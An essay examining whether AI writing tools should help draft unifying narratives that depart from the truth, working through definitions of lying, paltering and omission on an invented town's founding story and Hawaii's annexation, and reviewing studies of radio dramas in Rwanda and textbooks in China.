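# Should AI systems help write unifying stories that are not strictly true?

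## Requests for unifying stories, and the terms needed to judge them

A unifying narrative is a story about a group's origin, past or purpose that people tell to strengthen the members' attachment to one another. Nations, towns, churches and firms all have such stories. Some stick to the facts, while others contain false claims, add details without evidence, leave out what a fair account would include, or make no claim about what happened at all. Since Plato proposed a "noble lie" for the good of the city, philosophers have argued over whether a community may live by an untrue story. The argument now has a practical side because people ask AI language models (programs that write text on request) to draft these stories.

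The person or body that asks for the text is the commissioner. The audience is the people who will read or hear the finished text, and they are usually not in the conversation with the model. Five invented requests give an idea of the range:

- A town council wants a founding legend for an anniversary booklet, so that residents feel they belong to one place. The booklet will go to every household.
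- An education ministry wants a textbook chapter on national independence that will make ten-year-olds proud of their country. The pupils will sit an exam on it.
- Two veterans' associations from opposite sides of a civil war want a joint account that both can sign, because they hope to hold a single day of remembrance. Their members will read it, as will the families of the dead and, later on, people with no memory of the war.
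- The founder of a small religious community wants a new scripture, complete with the sayings of an ancient teacher, for members to recite together. Some of the audience will join years from now and may have no idea where the text came from.
- A coffee company wants an origin story in which two friends start the business in a garage. In fact it began with a bank loan and a rented office. The company hopes the story will make new staff loyal and customers fond of the brand.

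None of these commissioners explicitly asks for a lie, and a good writer could meet some of the requests without writing anything false. Judging these requests requires some terms, which are easier to learn from one case with definite facts.

### The town of 1921

A town council asks for an anniversary story that makes everyone feel they belong, including the families who descend from the smaller of the two villages that became the town in 1921. Only the larger village voted on the union. It annexed the smaller one after someone burned the smaller village's mill. The town's records contain all of this, and the councillors have read them.

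The council has asked for a certain effect on its readers and left the writer to decide what to say. Very different statements might produce that effect, and only some of them would be lies.

### Lying, deceiving and misleading

Philosophers have no universally accepted definition of lying, but one is close to standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives it four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Suppose the booklet says, "In 1921 both villages voted to become one town." If the councillors know that the smaller village held no vote and want residents to think it did, the sentence is a lie. A writer can lie to a general audience by publishing.

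The second ingredient concerns what the speaker believes, regardless of the facts. Councillors who had misread the records and thought both villages voted would be wrong, but they would not be lying. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, by contrast, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade turns out to be there. On the standard definition the prisoner lied, even though what he said was true.

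A writer with no belief either way is harder to classify. Suppose the council prints that two village elders shook hands on the bridge, and nobody has any idea whether they did. The standard definition does not make this a lie, because the councillors don't believe it is false. Some philosophers are stricter. For Thomas Carson, it is enough that the speaker does not believe the statement is true, and Seana Shiffrin holds that people lie when they assert something without qualification while agnostic about it. On the stricter view, many of the colourful details in founding legends would count as lies.

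To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief, so a lie deceives only the people who believe it. Suppose a resident whose grandmother worked at the mill reads the council's claim that both villages voted, and doesn't believe it. The council has lied to her without deceiving her. It has both lied to and deceived her neighbour, who moved to town last year and believes the claim. Deception also doesn't require words. The council could display an old ballot box, without a caption, in the smaller village's former hall so that visitors conclude the village voted.

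Whether silence counts as deception is disputed. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan say that keeping someone from acquiring a true belief is deception. Critics reply that it leaves the person ignorant rather than mistaken. On their view, a booklet that never mentions the mill deceives nobody unless the omission leads readers to believe something false. In an anniversary history it probably would, since readers who find no fire and no annexation in an account of the union will assume there was neither.

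A writer can also mislead using only true statements. For example, a writer might say, "Villagers went to the polls in 1921, and soon afterwards the two villages were one town." Each part is accurate, but most readers will think that both villages voted. Philosophers call this a palter. In their stock example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. On the standard definition, Mary isn't lying, because she believes what she says. Some philosophers do call it a lie, because she implies something she believes to be false. Both groups can agree that she has deceived John if he concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino.

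*Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) explains what is wrong with a palter, even when every word of it is true, by tying honesty to trust. On this account, an act is honest towards someone insofar as it gives that person good reason to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. In a conversation, cooperating includes giving as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires. The paper borrows the case of Saint Athanasius, who was rowing on a river when his persecutors came the other way and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away", he replied, and rowed on. He believed what he said, but he withheld the one thing they needed to know. The sentence about the polls is likewise truthful, in the sense that it fits the facts, but dishonest towards a reader who wants to know how the town came about.

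Nejati-Mehr and colleagues add that dishonesty can be justified or excused, as it plausibly was for a man whose life was in danger. Calling the council dishonest therefore does not settle whether it would be doing wrong, but it does mean the council has something to justify, even if it checks each sentence for accuracy.

### Must a liar intend to deceive?

Philosophers argue most about the fourth ingredient of the standard definition, the intention that the other person believe the statement. Carson describes a student who tells the dean that he did not cheat. The student knows that the dean knows he cheated, and he neither expects nor wants the dean to believe him. He denies it only because the dean never punishes anyone who hasn't confessed. Many people would still call that a lie. Carson argues that it is one because the student warrants the truth of his statement, meaning that he offers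 a kind of guarantee for it. Roy Sorensen gives a simpler explanation, that lying is asserting what one does not believe. He calls a lie that fools nobody a bald-faced lie.

The main reply is that when everyone knows a statement is false, nobody can be guaranteeing its truth, and perhaps nobody is really asserting it. Jennifer Saul discusses citizens of a totalitarian state who recite praise of the state that neither they nor their listeners believe, a case close to some official histories. Saul finds it somewhat reasonable to say that such recitals are no longer genuine lies, but calls the case tricky.

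The town's mayor might still declare each anniversary that both villages voted, even if every resident knew about the annexation. The mayor wouldn't be lying if lying requires an intention to deceive, but on Sorensen's view this would be a bald-faced lie.

Most requests can be judged without settling the dispute. Don Fallis notes in *Lying and Deception* (2010) that, even if the critics are right, one might still take the standard definition to capture the kind of lie that mainly interests philosophers. That kind of lie is also the one most at issue with unifying stories, because the commissioner usually wants someone to believe them. The council may not expect to fool the miller's grandchildren, but it can expect to fool newcomers and schoolchildren.

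### Fiction, and the two kinds of assertion

A novelist who writes sentences she believes are false is not lying, because she does not intend her readers to believe them. The council could likewise stage a pageant in which the spirit of the river marries a girl from one village to a boy from the other, without giving any resident a false belief about 1921.

The pageant is harmless in this respect because of its frame, meaning the signs in or around a text from which an audience can tell whether to take it as history, fiction, scripture or advertising. Here the frame is a stage and some costumes. In a booklet it might be the words "a legend" under the title. Without those words, readers may take the same tale, or at least its more believable parts, for history. A writer can also use a frame to mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "fiction lie", in which a novelist intends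 readers to take the book for a true story in disguise. This is a lie under the standard definition. Philosophers who think that lying requires an assertion disagree, but they can still call it deception if readers are misled.

An AI model's assertions can be sincere or performative. A sincere assertion is a statement that the speaker puts forward as true in their own voice. If a resident asks a model whether both villages voted in 1921, and it answers that only the larger one did, the resident can fairly take this as the model's own claim. A performative assertion is a statement that speaker and hearer both know is not the speaker's own claim. If a history teacher asks the model for a speech that a supporter of annexation could have given in 1921, and the model writes that the smaller village will be grateful within a year, the teacher does not take this as the model's opinion.

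*Assertion and Belief* (2026), a study of language models, draws a similar line. It classes acts such as reading and teasing as non-assertive because they do not present their content as the speaker's own claim. On its account, what the speaker may say in such an act depends on the act's norms rather than on what is true. These norms differ, so a persuasive essay, for instance, may leave out the other side's best points, but a summary of a debate may not.

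Performative assertion depends on what speaker and hearer both know, which is a problem when a text has more than one hearer. In an example from Nejati-Mehr and colleagues, Moritz, Kin and Bella go climbing together, and Bella is always fifteen minutes late. Moritz announces that they will meet at 16.15. Kin, who has discussed the problem with him, understands that he means 16.30, but Bella doesn't. The same sentence is therefore honest towards Kin and dishonest towards Bella.

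An anniversary story can have the same structure. The councillors know that they ordered the text and that the model is not vouching for it, so the draft is performative between model and council. But a resident who reads the story in a booklet under the town's crest will reasonably take it as a sincere assertion by the council. Using a machine does not change the council's position, because people can lie to one another through intermediaries that are not persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who enters false answers at a cash machine.

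It is harder to say whether the model itself could be lying, because the definitions all refer to beliefs and intentions. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that honesty applies only to systems that can aptly be treated as persons, and they take no stance on whether any AI system could be one. Much of the assessment does not depend on the answer. Anyone with the records can check whether a sentence in the draft is true, and anyone can ask a few readers what they believe about 1921 after reading it.

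### What sets a model's conduct

How a model responds to the council depends on its training, its developer's model specification, the instructions of the business that deploys it, and the user's request. In training, the developer adjusts the model using large amounts of text and graded responses until it tends to answer in certain ways. A model specification is a developer's published description of how its models should behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world have begun to publish them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its specification a constitution, writes it primarily for the model, and has Claude use it to produce some of the training material for later versions. OpenAI writes its specification mainly for human readers, as a target to train towards and test against,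 according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

OpenAI's specification also ranks the instructions that reach the model. Hard rules bind everyone, but businesses and users can change the defaults. For example, the model will generally mock a user who asks for it for fun, despite a default against abuse, but it should not help a user with a bomb. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 revision with the earlier version and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

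In the town's case, a software firm might sell a writing tool to local governments and instruct the model to keep its copy warm and positive. A clerk at the town hall then enters the council's request. The specification shows fairly well how the developer wants the model to respond, but it does not guarantee that the model will do so. OpenAI lists several reasons why its models fall short of its specification. Training can lag behind a revision or teach something nobody intended, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. Anthropic likewise warns readers of its constitution to expect a gap between what it intends and what happens.

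The model also has little information. As OpenAI points out, it can rely only on what is in the current interaction, and that rarely includes how the text will be used. The clerk may not paste in the records of 1921. The draft may end up in the pageant programme or in a school reader, and the model has to guess which unless the clerk mentions it.

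## Four ways a unifying story can depart from the truth

A pageant programme and a school reader need different checks because audiences take them differently and because a story can be untrue in more than one way. In an 1882 lecture, the French scholar Ernest Renan observed that a nation depends on its members forgetting parts of their past, and even on historical error, so progress in historical research can endanger it. In *Historical Truth, National Myths and Liberal Democracy*, Abizadeh (2004) asked whether a liberal democracy could defend such forgetting and error on its own principles. His answer includes a classification from the debate about nationalism that is useful here, separating four things that people call a national myth.

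A myth-as-lie is a story offered as history that contains false claims. Renan's "historical error" is an example. A myth-as-embellishment is also offered as history, but it adds details with no evidence for or against them. A myth-as-omission leaves out facts that would change what readers believe about the events it includes. Renan's forgetting is of this kind. A myth-as-story is one that members share and value without taking it as a claim about what happened. Abizadeh's example is the Bible as many Jews and Christians read it. They do not think all of its narratives are historically true, but they find inspiration and ethical guidance in them, and reading the same stories gives them something in common.

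The name "myth-as-lie" is slightly misleading, because nobody has to lie to produce one. A booklet claiming that both villages voted would be a myth-as-lie even if the councillors had misread the records. The label describes the text, so a reader can apply it without knowing what the writer, human or machine, believed.

### Stories that have to pass as history

Lies, embellishments and omissions can unite people only if they take the story as history. This is also why Abizadeh thinks that trying to justify such falsehoods publicly is self-defeating. He gives the example of the belief that Hawaii joined the United States voluntarily. Americans could not treat this as merely a good story and still use it in the same way, because it is supposed to explain why the United States has authority over the islands, and consent that nobody gave cannot explain that.

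The belief is hard to reconcile with the historical record. In January 1893 a group representing sugar planters and financiers deposed Queen Liliuokalani, with help from the American minister to Hawaii and American forces who came ashore. Four years later 21,269 Native Hawaiians signed a petition against annexation. According to the National Archives' *The 1897 Petition Against the Annexation of Hawaii*, that was more than half of the Native Hawaiians and people of mixed ancestry in that year's census. The annexation treaty then failed in the Senate because only 46 senators would support it, short of the two thirds it needed. In 1898 Congress annexed the islands anyway, by a joint resolution that needed only a simple majority in each house. In *Public Law 103-150* (1993), Congress apologised for the American part in the overthrow and acknowledged that Native Hawaiians had never directly given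 up their claim to sovereignty, whether through their monarchy or by a vote.

A writer who wanted to keep the voluntary version could still base it on a true fact. Eisenhower (1959), in *Proclamation 3309*, admitted Hawaii as a state after a majority of voters there had approved statehood that June. A textbook might say, "In 1959 the people of Hawaii voted to become the fiftieth state", and leave out everything before the Second World War. That sentence is true, and a fact-checker who looked only for false sentences would pass the chapter. But a pupil who had never heard of 1893 would still conclude that the islands came under American rule by consent, just as if the book had said so.

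### Why every history leaves things out

Omissions are hard to object to because all histories have them. The American philosopher Arthur Danto argued that a narrative of the past could not be complete even if records had no gaps and books had no page limits. He gave two reasons, and Abizadeh takes both seriously.

One reason is that historians describe events in terms of what came later. "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" is true, but nobody could have known it in 1618. Danto called this a narrative sentence, meaning one that refers to two events at different times and describes only the earlier. He imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens, as it happens, and records it immediately. The Chronicler would record the violence in Prague that set off the war, but not that a thirty-year war had begun. Later events keep making new descriptions of earlier ones true, so a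 complete account of any event would require a complete account of the future. On the night the mill burned, nobody could have called it "the fire before the annexation". If the town splits up again in 2040, historians will be able to describe 1921 as the start of a union that lasted 119 years.

Critics have questioned how much this argument proves. Haddock, in *Danto's Dialectic*, points out that the Chronicle would also contain later events. A historian with the entries for both 1618 and 1648 could work out that a thirty-year war began in 1618, and only the most recent events would have no later entries. *What did Danto show?* accepts that the Chronicler would miss something but denies that this is special to history. When a population of animals splits in two, for instance, a biologist cannot yet know whether a new species has begun. The town council doesn't need to settle this dispute.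 The facts that a fair account of 1921 needs have been in its records for about a century, so ignorance of the future doesn't justify leaving them out.

Danto's other reason, which matters more here, is that even someone who had witnessed the whole past would have to select from it. On his account, a historical narrative must report events that happened, let readers tell their order, explain them, and connect them by some standard of significance. Without that standard, the result is only a list, even if each event is explained. His mock example starts with Naram-Sin building a temple, moves to Philip III exiling the Moriscos, and ends with Danto himself waking at seven one morning in 1961. What counts as significant depends on what people are interested in.

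This is how historians judge one another's work. Van den Akker's *Knowledge and Narrative* compares two books about the beginnings of globalisation. One follows Andean travellers to the Spanish court, and the other starts from paintings by Vermeer. No trained historian would complain that the first book omits Vermeer or that the second omits the Andeans.

Every history leaves facts out, so if that alone makes a history a myth-as-omission, every history is one. The council could then justify leaving out the mill by saying that all history is selective.

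### When an omission is a fault

Abizadeh concedes that the objection is essentially correct. Historians have to choose among facts, but they may not state falsehoods or invent details, so lies and embellishments remain distinct faults. But he now counts only two sorts of omission as mythical.

An omission is a fault if the missing fact matters by the narrative's own criteria. Suppose three people signed a contract, and someone writes an account of the signing in which the number of parties matters but mentions only two. Every sentence is true, but readers will believe there were only two parties. Abizadeh says that such an account "emulates" a myth-as-lie.

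An omission can also be a fault because the criteria for what to include can't be justified in the setting where people use the story. Suppose the account of the signing is a love story about two of the signatories, who met there for the second time. It makes sense to leave out the third signatory. But if a lawyer then uses the story in court, in a case about the contract, a judge who relies on it will believe that there were only two parties. The writer did nothing wrong, because the omission only became a fault when the lawyer used the story for a purpose its criteria didn't suit.

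Whether an omission makes a narrative misleading can depend on what the narrative is about. Abizadeh considers a version of Canada's founding in which French and English settlers formed two founding nations, joined by consent in a bilingual state, and have welcomed immigrants ever since. It leaves out the Aboriginal peoples who already lived on the land. The colonists drove some of them off it, killed some in battle and subjugated them, while European diseases killed others. These facts make the founding look less consensual, and make it hard to see why only the French and English should count as founders. Abizadeh allows that this version could be legitimate as a history of relations between the French and the English, but it emulates a lie when told as an account of who Canadians are and what sort of state they should have.

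The correction can be short. Historica Canada's citizenship education guide, *Canada Past and Present*, introduces Indigenous peoples as the first inhabitants, with complex societies of their own, before describing the French and British, who set up colonies on Indigenous peoples' ancestral lands.

Checking a narrative against its own criteria is fairly straightforward. An assessor can read the title and opening, identify what the piece sets out to explain, and check the records for relevant facts. Whether the criteria are justifiable is an ethical question, and people can disagree about it while agreeing on every fact. Abizadeh's example is European identity. One history might present Europe as a Christian civilisation formed in combat with Islam, and another might follow the growth of human rights, religious toleration and democracy. The choice between them affects immigrants from non-Christian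 countries and bears on whether Turkey should join the European Union. Historical records can't settle it, because Europeans would partly be deciding what sort of people they want to be.

Both tests are necessary. If the council only had to satisfy the narrative's own criteria, it could call the booklet *The Larger Village in 1921* and leave out most of what happened across the river. But this booklet is for the whole town's anniversary and will go to every household, including those of the smaller village's descendants. A standard by which their side of the union doesn't matter would be hard to justify.

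### Four drafts of the anniversary story

Suppose the records also show that the villages stood on opposite banks of a river, that they shared a market, and that their children attended a joint school from 1923. Here are four drafts for the booklet, with the sentence that decides the kind in bold. The first is a myth-as-lie:

> Our two villages faced each other across the river and shared a market. **In 1921 both villages voted to become one town.** Two years later their children sat down together in a new school.

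The records contradict the sentence in bold, because only the larger village voted. The other sentences are accurate, which probably makes the false one easier to believe.

The next draft is a myth-as-embellishment:

> In 1921 the larger village voted for a union. It annexed the smaller village, which had no vote, after someone burned the mill there. **That evening an elder from each village walked to the middle of the bridge, and the two men shook hands.** Two years later the children sat down together in a new school.

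This is a fair account except for the handshake, which nobody can confirm or rule out. That detail matters because it suggests that the smaller village accepted the union at once. If someone found that the town had no bridge until 1930, the sentence about the handshake would be false and the draft would become a myth-as-lie. A model without the records cannot check whether the detail is false or only unverifiable.

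A myth-as-omission might read:

> **This is how two villages became one town.** They faced each other across the river and shared a market. They united in 1921, and two years later their children started at a new school together.

The fault lies in what the draft leaves out, and that opening is in bold because it makes the missing facts matter. A reader who wants to know how the villages became one town needs to hear about the vote, the annexation and the fire. If the draft began "This is how our school began", leaving them out would be much easier to defend.

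The last draft is a myth-as-story:

> **This is a legend we tell about our town.** The people on the two banks quarrelled so loudly that the spirit of the river could not sleep. One night she rose from the water and married a girl from one village to a boy from the other. By morning nobody could remember what the quarrel had been about.

Checking this story against the records serves no purpose. Abizadeh holds that a myth-as-story can be criticized only for what it treats as significant, including the lessons it teaches. Members might ask, for example, whether a warlike or patriarchal tale expresses who they want to be. A descendant of the miller could reasonably object to the river legend's ending, in which peace depends on everyone forgetting what happened.

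### From the pageant to the schoolbook

Suppose the council stages the legend as a pageant, with a narrator speaking the opening line. Some years later, an editor prints the legend in a school reader under the heading "How our town began". The editor cuts the opening line because there is no longer a narrator, and cuts the river spirit because she seems childish. In what remains, a girl from one village marries a boy from the other, the quarrel ends, and the villages become one town.

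Pupils now have every reason to take this as history. There is no evidence for the wedding, so it is an embellishment. The claim that it caused the union is false. The heading presents the text as an account of the town's beginnings, so leaving out the annexation is a fault by the text's own criteria. The story used to be a myth-as-story, but it now has all three of the other faults. Abizadeh expects the kinds to mix like this in practice.

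Restoring the spirit would not fully solve the problem. Most ten-year-olds would discount her, but some might still believe in the wedding and the friendly union. It would help more to state in the tale itself that it is a legend, for instance by ending with "and that is the legend, though the records show a harsher history". An editor can still cut that line, but removing the costumes won't accidentally remove it too.

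### Hard cases

Abizadeh's definitions leave a gap where the evidence is contested. Suppose a diary blames the fire on men from the larger village, while a newspaper of the time blames the miller, who had insurance. A draft that reads "Men from the larger village burned the mill" is not an embellishment, because some evidence supports it and nobody can show that it is false. It is probably best classed as an omission, because the sentence is about who set the fire, and the newspaper's account is therefore relevant by the sentence's own criteria. Reporting both accounts would fix the omission.

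But reporting both sides can also mislead. After the overthrow in Hawaii, a presidential investigation concluded that American representatives had abused their authority. A Senate committee then held hearings at which members of the new government defended the American minister's conduct. Someone writing in 1894 could truthfully have said that accounts differed, but readers would also need to know that the overthrow had put these witnesses' government in power.

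Exaggerated praise is easier to judge if we separate the praise from the facts it presupposes. Nobody could check "No town ever had braver founders", and few adults would take it as a measured claim. But "The founders generously took in the smaller village" presents a forced annexation as a gift. Abizadeh makes a related point against the political philosopher David Miller, who defends national myths partly on the ground that citizens can appeal to past sacrifices some of them made for others. If nobody made those sacrifices, it is hard to see how anyone could owe something in return.

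Even praise with no factual content shows what a community chooses to honour, and agreement doesn't always justify that choice. In *Myth*, Bottici discusses Wingo's view that a cult of national heroes is acceptable if every section of the nation consents to it, and objects that manipulation can produce consent. If the smaller village's descendants applaud the founders because nobody has told them about the mill, their applause does little to justify the speech.

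The scheme works least well when members read the same story differently. Abizadeh defines a myth-as-story by how the members understand it, as if they all understood it the same way. But some Jews and Christians believe biblical narratives that others read as literature, and some of the town's children may believe in the wedding. Abizadeh also notes that people can come to believe a fiction by repeating it, so a group's understanding may change even if the story's wording doesn't. It seems better to classify such a story separately for each audience. It can be a myth-as-story for the adults and a myth-as-lie for the children, just as Moritz's announcement about the climbing trip was honest towards Kin and dishonest towards Bella.

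How much the believers' mistake matters depends on what people use the story for. The Hawaii example suggests asking whether the story would still serve its purpose if everyone took it as legend. Parents who tell the tale of the wedding to make their children fond of the town lose nothing when the children stop believing it. But the miller's descendants might ask for his land back, and the council might reply that the villages became one family long ago, when the girl married the boy. That reply depends on the wedding having happened, so the records of 1921 become relevant again.

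## Whether shared stories hold groups together, and whether they must be believed

Abizadeh reads Renan's remark about forgetting and historical error as a claim about what keeps a large nation together, not as a criticism of nations. If Renan was right, a ministry that insists on an accurate textbook may be giving up some national unity.

This combines three claims that people tend to treat as one: that groups need shared stories, that the stories must be partly false, and that members must believe them. Someone can accept the first without accepting the other two. The river legend is a shared story that nobody has to believe, and a fair account of 1921 would be one that residents could believe without being wrong.

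### What Renan, Hobsbawm and Anderson claim

Renan worries about historians in *What is a Nation?* because, he says, political units begin in violence and research brings that violence back into view. In France, for example, a campaign of terror that lasted nearly a century joined the north to the south. His example of a useful error is the French belief, dating from the thirteenth century, that every noble family owed its rank to a king who had rewarded its services. This belief hid the nobility's origin in conquest.

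It is less clear what Renan means by forgetting. He tells his audience at the Sorbonne that every French citizen has forgotten the massacre of Protestants on St Bartholomew's Day and the thirteenth-century massacres in the south. But he names both without explaining them, so he presumably expected his listeners to know about them. The French phrase, *doit avoir oublié*, can also mean that citizens ought to have forgotten. He may have meant something closer to no longer holding the massacres against one another, which people can do while knowing what happened.

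Renan's evidence is a comparison between countries. In France, the Germanic conquerors adopted the religion and language of the people they conquered and married local women, and the populations merged. Under the Habsburgs and the Ottomans, the peoples stayed apart. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of false history, because people whose families have intermarried for centuries have little reason to remember who conquered whom. The forgetting could be a result of unity as easily as a cause.

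The rest of Renan's lecture describes sources of unity that a writer could build a national story on without saying anything false. Renan says that a nation rests on a shared legacy of memories and a present wish to go on living together. When he mentions glory, he specifies "true glory". He also thinks that shared suffering unites people more than shared joy, because mourning imposes duties.

The historian Hobsbawm writes in *Nations and Nationalism since 1780* that "Nationalism requires too much belief in what is patently not so." He attributes to Renan the view that getting its history wrong is part of being a nation, but this is a loose paraphrase, since Renan was talking about how nations are created. By nationalism, Hobsbawm means the principle that political and national boundaries should coincide, with the implication that duty to the nation overrides other public duties. He allows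 that someone can be proudly attached to Ireland and still write serious Irish history, but he doubts that a Fenian or an Orangeman, committed to one side of the political conflict over Ireland, could do so without setting those convictions aside. His complaint therefore mostly doesn't apply to ordinary attachment to a country or a town.

Hobsbawm adds in *History and nationalism* that where no suitable past exists, "it can always be invented". This describes what nationalists can do, but it doesn't imply that a group would fall apart if they didn't invent one.

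Anderson (1983), in *Imagined Communities*, defines a nation as an imagined political community because even in the smallest nation, members never meet most of the others, yet each has an image of belonging together. He argues that something people invent need not be fake. The theorist Ernest Gellner had written that nationalism invents nations where they do not exist. Anderson replies that Gellner equates inventing with fabricating, when it could just as well mean creating. Calling nations fake also implies that there are genuine communities to compare them with, and Anderson thinks every community too large for its members to know one another face to face is imagined. Javanese villagers, for instance, once pictured their ties to strangers as long chains of kinship and patronage.

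Anderson's best example is the tomb of the Unknown Soldier. Such tombs are either deliberately empty or hold remains that nobody can identify, and visitors know this. Anderson suggests that people would find it a kind of sacrilege if someone discovered the soldier's name. The tomb is a national symbol that moves people without giving them a false belief about what is in it.

This argument defends the existence of nations better than it defends the contents of their textbooks. A nation can be an imagined community in Anderson's sense and still print a falsehood in its textbooks about Hawaii in 1893. Anderson notes that nationalists see their nations as ancient while historians see them as modern, which is a disagreement about facts.

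To find out which of the claims is true, researchers have to measure how stories affect people. Quoting these three writers against one another won't settle it. Hobsbawm warns that the official ideology of a state or movement is a poor guide to what even its most loyal supporters think.

### A soap opera in Rwanda

The most direct evidence on whether shared stories must be believed comes from a radio soap opera that nobody presented as history. In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised a genocide that killed about three quarters of the Tutsi minority. Ten years later, the organisation LaBenevolencija produced the soap opera, *New Dawn*, to promote reconciliation. It follows two fictional communities that stand for the two ethnic groups, though the script never mentions ethnicity because the censors would not have allowed it. Land runs short, the government favours one community,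 and the other attacks it. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace.

In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Paluck tested the programme in a year-long randomised experiment with 480 adults, 40 from each of twelve communities. She paired similar communities and randomly chose one of each pair to hear *New Dawn*, while the other heard a soap opera about health. Once a month, research assistants played four twenty-minute episodes to each assembled group.

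Paluck measured both what listeners personally believed and what they thought was normal or proper behaviour among Rwandans. Personal beliefs hardly changed. *New Dawn* listeners were no more likely than the others to think that violence builds up gradually, that bystanders share responsibility for it, or that marriage between groups contributes to peace. The only two significant changes in personal beliefs went against the programme's message. For example, *New Dawn* listeners were less likely to believe that people can recover from trauma.

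Perceived norms did change. A year of *New Dawn* would have lowered someone's chance of advising their children to marry within their own group from 50% to roughly 40%. Listeners were also more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree, and less likely to call it naive to trust others. But they were just as likely as the health listeners to say there was mistrust in their community.

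*New Dawn* also changed behaviour. At the end of the year, Paluck's team gave each community a stereo and the programme on cassette, then noted how people decided to share them. In the health groups, someone usually suggested giving everything to the local authority, and the rest agreed. The team counted one dissenting opinion and one remark about the group's ability to cooperate across the six health communities, compared with seven of each across the six *New Dawn* communities. The story made people both cooperate more and argue more, which may not be the kind of unity a council wants.

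The experiment is good evidence that a story can affect how people treat one another even if they don't take it as fact. The listeners knew they were hearing a drama, but they still cried out when a character was beaten, and some used the villain's name as a nickname for accused killers in their community.

Some kind of belief was probably still involved. Paluck suggests that people who listen in a group learn what their neighbours have heard and how they reacted to it. If so, listeners came to believe something about other Rwandans, and that belief could be false. A fiction could therefore mislead people about the present even if nobody takes it as history. If the river legend showed both villages dancing at the wedding, a descendant of the miller might conclude that everyone else in town is content with how the union came about.

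The experiment supports only limited conclusions. Both sets of communities met every month and followed a serial together, so the differences come from the content of *New Dawn*, and the experiment doesn't compare having a shared story with having none. Many of the measures relied on a single question. Paluck didn't establish whether the new norms would last. *New Dawn* was also meant to change how people handle conflict, not to tell them where their nation came from.

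### State radio and school textbooks

In *Erasing Ethnicity?* (2019), the economists Blouin and Mukand studied the Rwandan government's attempt to replace ethnic identity with a national one. Rwanda is so hilly that some villages can't receive the state station, Radio Rwanda. In 2013 and 2014, Blouin and Mukand ran a survey and experiments with 438 farmers from 52 villages, then compared villages with and without reception.

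One experiment measured how readily people sorted others by ethnicity. Participants saw photographs of four Hutu and four Tutsi men and heard a neutral statement about each, such as that he liked long walks. Later, in a surprise test, they had to match the statements to the faces. People who sort by ethnicity tend to confuse one Tutsi with another, or one Hutu with another. If participants had guessed at random, about 42% of their mistakes would have been within an ethnic group. The actual average was 86%. In villages with reception, the share was 10 to 13 percentage points lower.

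The other results were consistent with this. When participants chose strangers as partners for a face-to-face task, those from villages with reception were 15.6 percentage points more likely to pick someone of the other ethnicity. They also rated their trust in the other group about a quarter of a point higher on a four-point scale. In a game where players privately decided how much money to entrust to a partner, people from villages with reception offered 47% more to partners of the other ethnicity. Trust within each ethnic group didn't change.

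People may have been pretending, since Rwandan law punishes what it calls "genocide ideology" and the ruling party has informants in the villages. Critics have described the country's reconciliation as a performance for the authorities. To check this, Blouin and Mukand had some participants play the trust game in public. Public offers were over 25% higher than private ones in villages without radio reception, which suggests people were performing, but the two were about the same in villages with reception. This is decent evidence that the radio changed more than public behavior, though the researchers couldn't assign villages to hear it and had to rule out other differences statistically, including past coverage by the station that had incited the genocide.

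It is hard to tell how much of the unifying content was untrue. A senior official said the policy stressed the unifying parts of Rwandan history and played down the divisive ones, so the selection was deliberate. Blouin and Mukand also cite a newspaper report that new school textbooks present the division between Hutu and Tutsi as an invention of Belgian colonial rule. That is at best a severe simplification, since by their own summary both groups had settled in the region by the end of the fifteenth century and colonial rule hardened the resentment between them.

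But the radio carried more than history. Radio Rwanda was over five times more likely than private stations to discuss national identity positively, and much of that could have been exhortation with no historical content. It also broadcast *New Dawn*, an openly fictional drama. The comparison between villages can't separate the effects of slanted history, slogans and fiction. None of the four main measures covered listeners' beliefs about Rwanda's past.

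Radio can also unite people against another group. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) used the same kind of variation in reception to study the station that broadcast hatred of Tutsis during the genocide. The broadcasts increased militia violence in villages where people could hear them. They also increased participation in neighbouring villages, and this indirect effect accounted for more of the violence than the direct one. A story that makes one group feel closer can be a disaster for the people it leaves out, so measuring attachment alone would be a poor way to judge such a story.

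Between 2004 and 2010, China's provinces introduced a new high school politics curriculum, with new textbooks, in different years. The government wanted it, among other things, to build a national identity that would bridge ethnic groups. For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who had entered high school in 29 provinces between 2006 and 2009. Some had studied the new textbooks, and others had just missed them. The staggered introduction allowed the researchers to separate the textbooks' effect from differences between provinces and from changes that affected a whole age group.

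The books changed many political opinions in the direction the government wanted. Students who had used them trusted officials more, thought bribery was rarer, saw China as more democratic and were more sceptical of unrestrained markets. These students knew that the Communist Party shapes the curriculum, and they could find other views online.

The textbooks improved students' opinion of the government, but their effect on national identity was less clear. Students expressed a slightly stronger sense of national identity and a slightly more multi-ethnic idea of the nation, but neither difference was statistically significant. They were also no more likely to have cooperated with members of ethnic minorities. The books may still have had some effect on unity, since a survey can miss a small effect and students at an elite university may differ from everyone else. But these results should make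 an education ministry less confident that such textbooks will bring students closer to one another.

The new politics books mostly dealt with institutions and values, where slant is easier to find than plain falsehood. For instance, one stated aim was to stress that the government follows the rule of law. The study compares one official presentation with an older one and wasn't designed to test whether students would have responded differently to a franker book.

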